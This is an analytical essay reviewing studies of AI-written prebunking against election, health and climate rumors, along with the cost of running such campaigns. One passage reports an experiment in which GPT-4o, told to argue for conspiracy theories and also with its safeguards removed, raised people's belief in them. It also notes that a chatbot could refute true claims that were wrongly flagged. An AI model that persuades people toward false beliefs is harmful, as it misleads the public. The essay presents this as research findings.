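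These averages include people who barely used the chatbot. Among participants who engaged with their chatbot or article, the immediate effect was larger, at −0.463, but the later one was about the same as for everyone, at −0.217. The larger figure is less trustworthy because people chose whether to engage, and slightly fewer did so when the chatbot talked about rumors, so the groups were no longer strictly random.

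Another concern is that 2,662 of the 8,093 people assigned to a group are missing from the final sample, and the loss was slightly higher in the inoculated group (34% compared with 32%). To see how much this could matter, the team recalculated the effect under the two most extreme assumptions about who the extra dropouts were. The simple estimate of −0.31 became −0.14 in one case and −0.48 in the other, so inoculation still lowered belief in both.

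Only 37% of the sample passed both of the survey's attention checks. Among these 2,017 people, the immediate effect was −0.316, almost the same as for the full sample. The later effect was −0.332, so it did not fade in this group. However, the team ran this analysis after seeing the data, and the group is small.

### Rumors that the messages did not mention

Inoculation also lowered participants' belief in the topic they had not been assigned. For instance, people whose chatbot had discussed dead voters became less inclined to believe that noncitizens were swaying elections. Oddly, the reported effect was larger than on the assigned topic, at −0.480 immediately and −0.436 after the election. Linegar and colleagues conclude that prebunking builds broader resistance to election rumors.

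It would be strange if a message worked better against rumors it never mentioned than against those it refuted. The likely explanation is that the two figures use different scales. The paper describes both as running from 0 to 10, but its own tables do not fit that. In a simple model in the appendix, a placebo participant's later belief in the other topic is about 1.21 + 0.893 × their earlier belief. Another table puts the average rise in this group at about 0.17. If *x* is the average earlier belief, then

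*x* + 0.17 = 1.21 + 0.893*x*

and *x* is about 9.7. On a scale that ends at 10, this would mean that nearly everyone fully believed the other topic's rumors, even though the average for the assigned topic was 4.7. The same calculation for the assigned topic gives a sensible answer of just under 5.

Each topic had two rumors, so the other-topic score is probably the sum of two ratings and runs from 0 to 20. If so, the effect per rumor would be about −0.24 immediately and −0.22 after the election. Inoculation would then have worked somewhat better at first on the rumors it refuted and about equally well on both topics a week later.

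Even at half the reported size, this spillover is useful. But the topics are closely related. Both involve the claim that ineligible people are on the voter rolls, so an explanation of how officials check the rolls answers both. The result does not suggest that a message about elections would protect anyone from a vaccine rumor. The chatbot may also have made people more doubtful of any statement about election problems, including accurate ones, since the team reports no questions about true claims in this trial that could rule this out. For the August trial, they had planned to test whether articles lowered belief in other election rumors, but the preprint doesn't discuss the result.

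### Why the gain in election confidence faded

People who believe a rumor less may not become more confident in elections. In the August trial, confidence that the country's votes would be counted accurately fell in both groups after the Breitbart article, from 6.62 to 6.25 in the placebo group and from 6.69 to 6.52 in the inoculated group, so the inoculation article prevented about half of the drop. In the second trial, it raised this confidence by 0.163 points compared with the placebo, with the largest gain among Republicans (0.245). People were already more confident that their own ballot and their county's votes would be counted correctly, and the article had no clear effect on that confidence.

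Neither gain was statistically significant at the follow-up. Linegar and colleagues attribute the second trial's result to the "winner effect", the tendency of people to trust an election more after their side wins. After Donald Trump won, Republicans' confidence shifted by roughly a full point relative to Democrats', about six times the effect of the inoculation.

This can explain why the later estimate is so imprecise, but probably not the whole loss. The winner effect applied to both groups, so it should not erase a difference between them unless news of the result replaced whatever the inoculation had changed. The gain also disappeared in August, with no election in between. A more likely reason is that confidence in elections depends on many things besides the one or two rumors a message refutes. We also can't conclude from the second trial that the gain was gone, since its data fit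 any effect from about −0.06 to 0.21, a range that includes 0.163.

Accounts of the August trial disagree on whether the effect on election confidence was still measurable a week later. Caltech says it was, but the preprint reports that it was not, and the journal abstract claims persistence only for belief in rumors. It is safer not to assume that the effect on confidence lasted.

### Chatbots against articles, and machines against people

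The team assigned about 90% of participants to chatbots because it mainly wanted a precise estimate of their effect, which left the estimate for articles imprecise. Articles lowered belief by 0.37 points more than chatbots did, but the standard error of that gap was 0.19, so the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. If the team had divided the same people evenly, the standard error would have been about 0.12, and the same gap would have been clearly significant. The uneven split may therefore have kept the team from detecting an advantage for articles that would matter to any agency choosing between the two.

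Neither trial compared the machine-written messages with human-written ones, so it is unclear whether messages written by experts would work better. Results for human-written messages from other experiments would not answer this, because those experiments used different rumors, questions and audiences.

A vaccine trial shows why chatbots need to be compared with existing health messages, and not only with no message. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Some talked to a chatbot for three minutes, some read official health material and some received no message. Compared with no message, the chatbots raised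 parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points out of 100. But the official material did at least as well, and its effect lasted through a 45-day follow-up, while the chatbots' effect had faded by day 15.

That trial measured intentions to vaccinate, not belief in a particular rumor. The evidence on inoculation against health rumors that Baydili and colleagues review has the same gap. In an experiment by Iles and colleagues, 854 women read misinformation about breast cancer screening. Some first read an inoculation message explaining five common features of misinformation, which reduced the damage to their attitudes and intentions. The review does not present that message as machine-written. It also describes a system by Malek and colleagues that sorts COVID-19 misinformation and generates replies to it, but they tested it only on stored data, not on readers. To find out whether a machine-written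 refutation reduces belief in the vaccine rumor, an agency would have to give it to people and measure whether they believe the rumor less.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Linegar and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended conversations with AI have produced larger effects than theirs. The best-known example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted with it about an unrelated subject. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell slightly too. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's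 claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

The effect in the second election trial was about 7% of the average starting belief. However, a large effect was easier to find in the conspiracy study, because everyone in it already believed the theory and belief had plenty of room to fall. Many voters in the election trials doubted the rumors from the start. Participants in the conspiracy study also did not read an article promoting the theory afterward.

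Linegar and colleagues' chatbot followed a script about two rumors, whereas GPT-4 Turbo responded to each person's own reasons for their belief. Someone who believes in a vaccine cover-up because of a particular leaked document needs an explanation of that document, which a general article is unlikely to contain. But these tailored responses are debunking, and they can't be prepared in the same way before people have formed their reasons.

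In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers changed the model's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. The effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence. This agrees with Carey and colleagues' finding about the forewarning. Brendan Nyhan, who worked on that study, explains in Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) that prebunking works because it gives people "novel facts about how elections are secured".

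However, false claims can also persuade people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. The standard version gave similar results. A corrective conversation afterward reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote a theory.

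Such a model would probably also be persuasive if a faulty detector flagged a true claim for it to refute. People who read wrong verdicts on headlines shifted their beliefs in the wrong direction, and a conversation that addresses a person's own reasons could have a stronger effect. Instructing the model to use only accurate information is an easy precaution, but it can't help when the model is mistaken about what is accurate.

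### A warning about the source, a correction, or both

Linegar and colleagues compared inoculation with a placebo, not with a correction given afterward. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Emily Spearing and colleagues (2025) tested both, but they used ChatGPT to produce the misinformation and designed the remedies themselves.

The misleading article argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the second of two experiments, it cited made-up experts, statistics and quotations. Some of the 620 participants first read a 301-word warning that AI tools can be biased and invent evidence. Others read the article and then a 77-word note, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and listed common criticisms of the theory. A third group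 read both the warning and the note. Everyone then rated seven statements about the subject.

The warning reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations, and the correction reduced it by 0.36. Only the correction's effect was statistically significant, which is why people often summarize the result as showing that debunking worked and inoculation didn't. But the difference between the two effects was not significant, so the experiment does not show that one is better. The group that received both was influenced less than the groups that received only one, and its answers were not clearly different from those of people who had never read the misleading article. With only about 100 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed some remaining influence.

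These effects are modest compared with the averages that Spearing and colleagues cite from earlier reviews, which are 0.43 for inoculation and 0.82 for corrections. Their own warning contained nothing about economics, and they suspect that readers became wary of the source but didn't know enough to see what was wrong with the arguments. This result suggests that a general warning about AI or misinformation is a poor substitute for a refutation. It doesn't count against Linegar and colleagues' articles, which did contain facts about the rumor.

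Participants answered the questions about a minute after reading, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect of either remedy lasts. The researchers also note that they used only misleading AI-written articles, so they could not tell whether the warning would make people reject accurate information as well.

*Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) compared the two timings more directly in an experiment in four EU countries. It assigned people to a prebunk, a debunk or no message, and covered three false claims about climate change and three about COVID-19. Half of the messages named the European Commission as their source. Spearing and colleagues list the experiment among the studies in which debunking worked slightly better, though they conclude from the wider literature that the two are about equally effective.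 An organization that drafts its messages with a language model can prepare both.

### Visitors to a debunking website

Experiments pay people to read what the researchers give them. Cook, Winkler and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Skeptical Science Rebuttals in Reducing Climate Misperceptions*, instead studied people who had found a refutation on their own. From November 2021 to July 2025, a pop-up on the Skeptical Science website invited visitors who had arrived from Google to take part. Participants rated their agreement with one climate fact or myth on a six-point scale, and rated it again if they scrolled to the end of the page.

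Volunteers and experts, not a model, wrote these refutations. But they are an important comparison because other researchers are using the site's content to develop systems that write climate refutations automatically.

The study collected 6,261 completed surveys. The pages reduced agreement with the myths, as intended, but they also reduced agreement with the facts. Both effects were small but statistically significant, and they largely cancelled out, so readers' overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

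There was no control group, so it is hard to tell what caused these changes. At the start, 46.3% of visitors gave the most accurate answer possible. Someone who already strongly agrees with a fact can only stay there or move down, so a few careless second answers would lower the average even if the page had no effect. This could explain part of the fall in agreement with facts. Careless answers from people who already strongly disagreed with a myth would have raised average agreement, so the fall in agreement with myths is the more believable result.

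The same problem affects the finding that visitors with the least accurate views improved the most. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, whatever they read in between. Among visitors who started on the inaccurate half of the scale, 7.2% moved to the accurate half. A control group that read an unrelated page would have shown how many people switch anyway.

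The people who finished were also a small and unusual group. The site showed the pop-up to 858,016 visitors, 13,432 agreed and answered the first question, and fewer than half of those reached the end. Half of the people who finished spent a minute or less on the survey and the page. Cook and colleagues kept the fast readers in the data because real visitors skim. That is reasonable for a website study, and it gives a more realistic idea of what to expect from a published refutation than an experiment in which everyone has to read the text.

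The researchers then looked at the three best and three worst performing pages among the 20 with the most data. The best ones generally gave readers a clear replacement fact. For example, the page on the myth that climate impacts aren't bad repeatedly stated that the harms far outweigh the benefits. The worst ones lacked a clear replacement fact. One answered the claim that the planet is cooling with "it's warming", which only denies the myth, and then discussed ocean cycles and statistical methods without connecting them to the main point. The other two dealt with the argument that CO2 was much higher in the distant past, but never clearly explained that the sun was cooler then.

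The cooling page was the only one of the six that named the fallacy, and it came second to last. Six pages are too few to conclude that naming a fallacy doesn't help, especially since the researchers chose them after seeing the results. But the comparison suggests that explaining the fallacy can't make up for a missing fact. This is a concern for machine-written refutations, because the models that wrote truth sandwiches about climate myths did better on the fallacy than on the facts.

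## What inoculation costs when the writing is cheap

A language model can draft an inoculation message for a few cents or less, but people still have to establish the facts, check the text and get it to readers. In their first paper, Linegar and colleagues conclude that effective inoculation no longer demands "proportional human effort", meaning effort that grows with the number of rumors. Whether that is right depends on how much of the human work has to be repeated for each rumor.

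### The parts of the cost

| Symbol | Cost | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Building the prompt and the fact base | Nothing, since the organization pays once |
| *d* | Drafting one message | The number of messages, *M* |
| *r* | Checking one message | The number of messages, *M* |
| *v* | Delivering one message to one person | The number of people, *N* |
| *k* | Doses per person | How quickly the effect fades |

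The cost of reaching one person is then

cost per person = (*F* + *M* × (*d* + *r*)) ÷ *N* + *k* × *v*

The first term shrinks as the audience grows, because the cost of writing and checking is spread over more people. The second term stays the same whatever the audience size.

A campaign that reaches people without changing their beliefs is a waste of money, so a second formula divides by the effect:

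cost per point = cost per person ÷ (*e* × *s*)

Here *e* is the drop in belief on a scale from 0 to 10, and *s* is the share of the audience who later encounter the rumor. The share matters because inoculation mostly prevents a rise in belief, so people who never encounter the rumor have less to gain.

### A worked example

Suppose a health agency wants to answer 50 rumors about a new vaccine and reach a million people, each of whom sees one message. For each message, the model reads 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), made up of the prompt, the facts and an article promoting the rumor, and then writes 1,500 tokens. The prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list of November 2026 and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page.

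| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Cost of 50 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $8.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 and $10 | $1.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.09 |

A model that reasons at length before answering produces more output, but ten times as much would bring the GPT-6 Astra bill to only $42.50. Web search adds a cent per query, plus the cost of reading the results.

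The other figures are assumptions. An expert earning $60 an hour spends 80 hours on the prompt and fact base ($4,800) and half an hour checking each message ($1,500). Delivery costs 5 cents a person ($50,000). With GPT-6.1 Sol as the writer, the total is about $56,300. Delivery accounts for 89% of that and drafting for 0.003%.

| Plan | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | $56,300 | 5.6 cents |
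| No checking | $54,800 | 5.5 cents |
| A human writer spends a day on each message | $75,500 | 7.6 cents |
| Everyone gets a second dose | $106,300 | 10.6 cents |
| A chatbot on Claude Haiku 5.5 replaces the article | $67,100 | 6.7 cents |
| A chatbot on GPT-6.1 Sol replaces the article | $272,300 | 27 cents |
| Everyone gets all 50 messages | $2.5 million | $2.51 |

Dropping the checks saves less than 3%, and if one of the 50 messages is wrong, 20,000 people receive it. In any campaign that pays for delivery, the saving is not worth the risk.

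The model saves about a quarter of the total compared with a human writer, and a much larger share when the audience is small. A county health office that reaches 10,000 people would pay about $6,800 with the model and $26,000 without it, because delivery costs only $500 either way. An organization that reaches readers through its own website or mailing list would also save a large share, because its delivery costs are low.

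The chatbot figures are based on each person sending six messages and three agents handling each one, as in the election trial. Together, the agents read 16,000 tokens and write 400 for every message, which comes to about 22 cents per conversation on GPT-6.1 Sol and 1 cent on Claude Haiku 5.5. Reusing stored text at a discount could cut the GPT-6.1 Sol cost by roughly three quarters. The agency pays to write an article once, however many people read it, but pays for every chatbot conversation. In their second trial, Linegar and colleagues found no clear benefit that would justify the extra expense.

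The last row of the table is a problem for topic-specific inoculation in general. A model can write 50 messages as easily as one, but someone who needs protection from 50 rumors has to see all 50, which takes 50 times as much attention as seeing one. Technique-based inoculation avoids this problem if one lesson really does cover many rumors.

The second election trial found an effect of 0.32 points immediately and 0.20 points about a week later. Based on those effects, the basic plan costs about 18 cents per point immediately and 28 cents per point later if everyone in the audience encounters the rumor. If only one person in ten encounters it, the immediate cost could be as high as $1.76 per point.

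A reminder would double the delivery cost. Even if it restored the effect to 0.32 points, the cost per point would be 33 cents, compared with 28 cents without it. The agency would do slightly better to spend the second $50,000 on another million people, provided there are another million worth reaching. By this calculation, a reminder is worth the money only if the effect would otherwise fall below about 0.17 points.

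### What delivery has cost in practice

The 5-cent figure comes from a field experiment in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022). The researchers ran two inoculation videos as YouTube advertisements in the United States, one about emotional language and one about false dichotomies (presenting two options as the only ones). YouTube showed them to about 5.4 million people, and 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Prices from two other social media campaigns allow a comparison. People made the videos in all three campaigns, but a platform charges the same to show an advertisement whoever wrote it.

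| Campaign | Ad spending | Cost per view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, United States | About $48,000 | 5 cents for 30 seconds | About 5 more viewers in 100 recognized the technique, usually within a day |
| X, United States, 2021 and 2022 | $15,563 | 11 cents | No meaningful change in what people posted |
| Instagram, Britain, 2025 | About $7,300 | 16 cents for at least half of a 19-second video | 21 more viewers in 100 recognized the technique |

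The Instagram figures come from van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. Their advertisement warned people aged 18 to 34 about fearmongering, with a fake headline linking yoga to cancer as the weak dose. It cost $8.25 per thousand showings, or about 2 cents for each of the 375,597 people it reached. Only 12% of those people watched at least half of the advertisement, so the cost per person who did was 16 cents.

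Dividing the cost by the gain in recognition gives about $1 for each additional person who could spot the technique on YouTube and 76 cents on Instagram. The Instagram result is less certain because only 806 people answered the poll, about 1% or less of those invited, and it asked one question with two possible answers. The viewers had also chosen to keep watching, so they were probably more interested than the comparison group. The YouTube sample was much larger, at 22,632 answers, but the effect narrowly missed the minimum size the team had set in advance as worth caring about.

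The X campaign mostly targeted followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. According to *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, X's privacy rules meant that only about 30% of the users on the researchers' list could receive the advertisements, and about a quarter of those did, or roughly 7.5% of the intended audience. The low exposure may well explain why the researchers found no effect, and it shows how hard it is to buy access to the people who most need a message.

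Google has run much larger campaigns. In the fall of 2022, people in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia saw its Jigsaw unit's videos on false claims about Ukrainian refugees 38 million times, according to Fortune (2023). Google also showed videos before the 2024 European elections. *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, a report by Moonshot, which helped run that campaign, gives an average gain in recognizing manipulation of 1.53%, or at least 1.5 million people. At 5 cents per viewer, reaching the campaign's audience of 120 million would cost $6 million, or about $4 for each person who improved. Google owns YouTube, so its real cost may have been lower.

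Moonshot also divided its laboratory results by six before comparing them with the live campaign, because earlier research had found that effects shrink by about that much outside the laboratory. The election trials were run in online surveys that participants had agreed to take. If their effects shrank as much in a live campaign, the immediate cost in the worked example would rise from 18 cents to about $1.06 per point.

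Even that assumes a 5-cent view is as good as reading an article. The articles in the election trials take a minute or more to read, so an advertiser would usually have to persuade people to click through to one. The Instagram advertisement drew 3,324 clicks at $2.21 each. At that price, bringing a million readers to an article or a chatbot would cost $2.2 million, and a point of belief change would cost about $7. A campaign designed to attract clicks would probably do better than one designed to attract views. Still, a message that works in the advertisement itself has a large advantage. None of these trials tested whether a machine-written message about a particular rumor still works when it is that short.

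### Does human effort still grow with the number of rumors?

The claim by Linegar and colleagues is true of drafting, because their reviewers worked on the prompt rather than each article. In Caltech's account, Linegar calls this a way to "front-load human effort and expertise".

In the election trials, CISA had already investigated the rumors and published the answers, an advantage that a new campaign may lack. The cost of that work does not appear in the experiment. For a new rumor, someone has to find out what happened, and a general prompt can't do that. If this takes three hours per rumor, 50 rumors would add $9,000 to the agency's bill, more than the prompt and the checking combined.

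The human hours then look like this:

| | 50 rumors | 500 rumors |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes each message (8 hours, plus half an hour of checking) | 425 hours | 4,250 hours |
| A model writes each message (80 hours of setup, then 3.5 hours per rumor) | 255 hours | 1,830 hours |

Under these assumptions, human effort still grows in proportion to the number of rumors, but at less than half the rate. Leaving out the half hour of checking would lower the second line to 1,580 hours for 500 rumors. Human effort would stop growing with the number of rumors only if an organization also trusted a model to establish the facts, which is hardest for breaking news.

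Linegar and colleagues also note that fighting rumors at scale would require a system to identify new rumors and deliver messages to people who haven't seen them yet. Software can do much of the identification cheaply, as Allaham and colleagues showed when they fine-tuned a climate detector for $106.65. Delivery has to happen quickly because the message must reach people before the rumor does.

Large campaigns need people for other reasons too. Jigsaw consulted experts from more than a dozen organizations for the refugee videos, according to its *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*. The 2024 campaign, with videos in 27 languages, involved 12 expert interviews, a creative agency, and partner organizations that reviewed and distributed the material. A model could now do much of the translation and some of the scriptwriting. It would be less help in persuading a German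 library network or a Polish fact-checker to put its name on the videos, and those names matter because people's response to a message depends partly on who is speaking.

### The same models make false claims cheap

People who spread false claims pay the same prices for drafting and skip most of the other costs. At 3.5 cents per article on GPT-6.1 Sol, the $1,500 the agency spends checking 50 messages would buy about 43,000 false articles. They need no fact base or reviewer, and delivery is free if readers share the articles. Publishing a false story online now costs almost nothing. By comparison, Jigsaw's account of the refugee campaign describes how KGB agents paid people in the winter of 1959–1960 to paint swastikas on synagogues in Germany, to create the impression that antisemitism was returning.

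Sinclair says in Caltech's account that AI has made fiction cheaper to produce while "verified truthful information is still expensive". This is the main reason to doubt that cheap writing helps both sides equally, since it removes most of the cost of producing a false claim but only a small part of the cost of producing a good answer.

However, many of the 43,000 articles would repeat the same claim, which one message can answer, and most would find few readers. Authors who want guaranteed views still have to pay the advertising price. The agency's workload depends on how many different claims reach a large audience, and cheap writing may have raised that number much less than the number of articles.

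The extra falsehoods can still make answers take more work, because fabricated documents and fake expert statements take time to investigate. On X, a large increase in misleading posts would also leave raters less time for each one. In the formula, these effects raise *r*, the one part of the writing cost that was already significant.

### Who pays

Google has paid for much of the prebunking that has reached the public. It funded the Instagram study and its advertisements through Jigsaw, which also helped design the YouTube videos. Two of the Instagram researchers, van der Linden and Roozenbeek, have received research funding from Jigsaw, and the other three work for Reality Team, the organization that helped run the campaign. An independent group should repeat the Instagram result before anyone plans a budget around it, though these ties are not a reason to dismiss the results. The John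 Randolph Haynes and Dora Haynes Foundation funded the first election trial.

Other sources of money have shrunk. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. In March, CISA cut about $10 million a year from two cybersecurity centers, one of which served election offices. In April, the National Science Foundation canceled many grants for misinformation research. These cuts reduced funding for the expensive parts of the work, because fact-checkers and election-security staff establish the facts that a model needs. A state election office can afford the $1.75 for drafting but may not have anyone to investigate the rumor.

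Some of the remaining money comes with limits on subject matter. Google's 2024 videos did not mention elections, and Moonshot explains that the campaign taught general tactics partly to avoid judging sensitive or political topics. An earlier campaign in Germany avoided the war in Ukraine, energy and COVID-19 for fear of increasing polarization. The refugee videos were an exception. A company with customers of every political leaning has good reason to be cautious, but this caution excludes the topic-specific messages that language models have made much cheaper to write.

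Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that social media companies could offer free advertising for inoculation videos. This would remove the largest expense in the worked example, but it would also let the companies choose which messages qualify. In October 2025 Meta stopped selling political and social issue advertisements in the European Union, and the ban might cover a health agency or election office's message about a contested rumor. The agency or office would then have to rely on its own website, local news outlets and partner groups, which cost less money than advertising but take more staff time.
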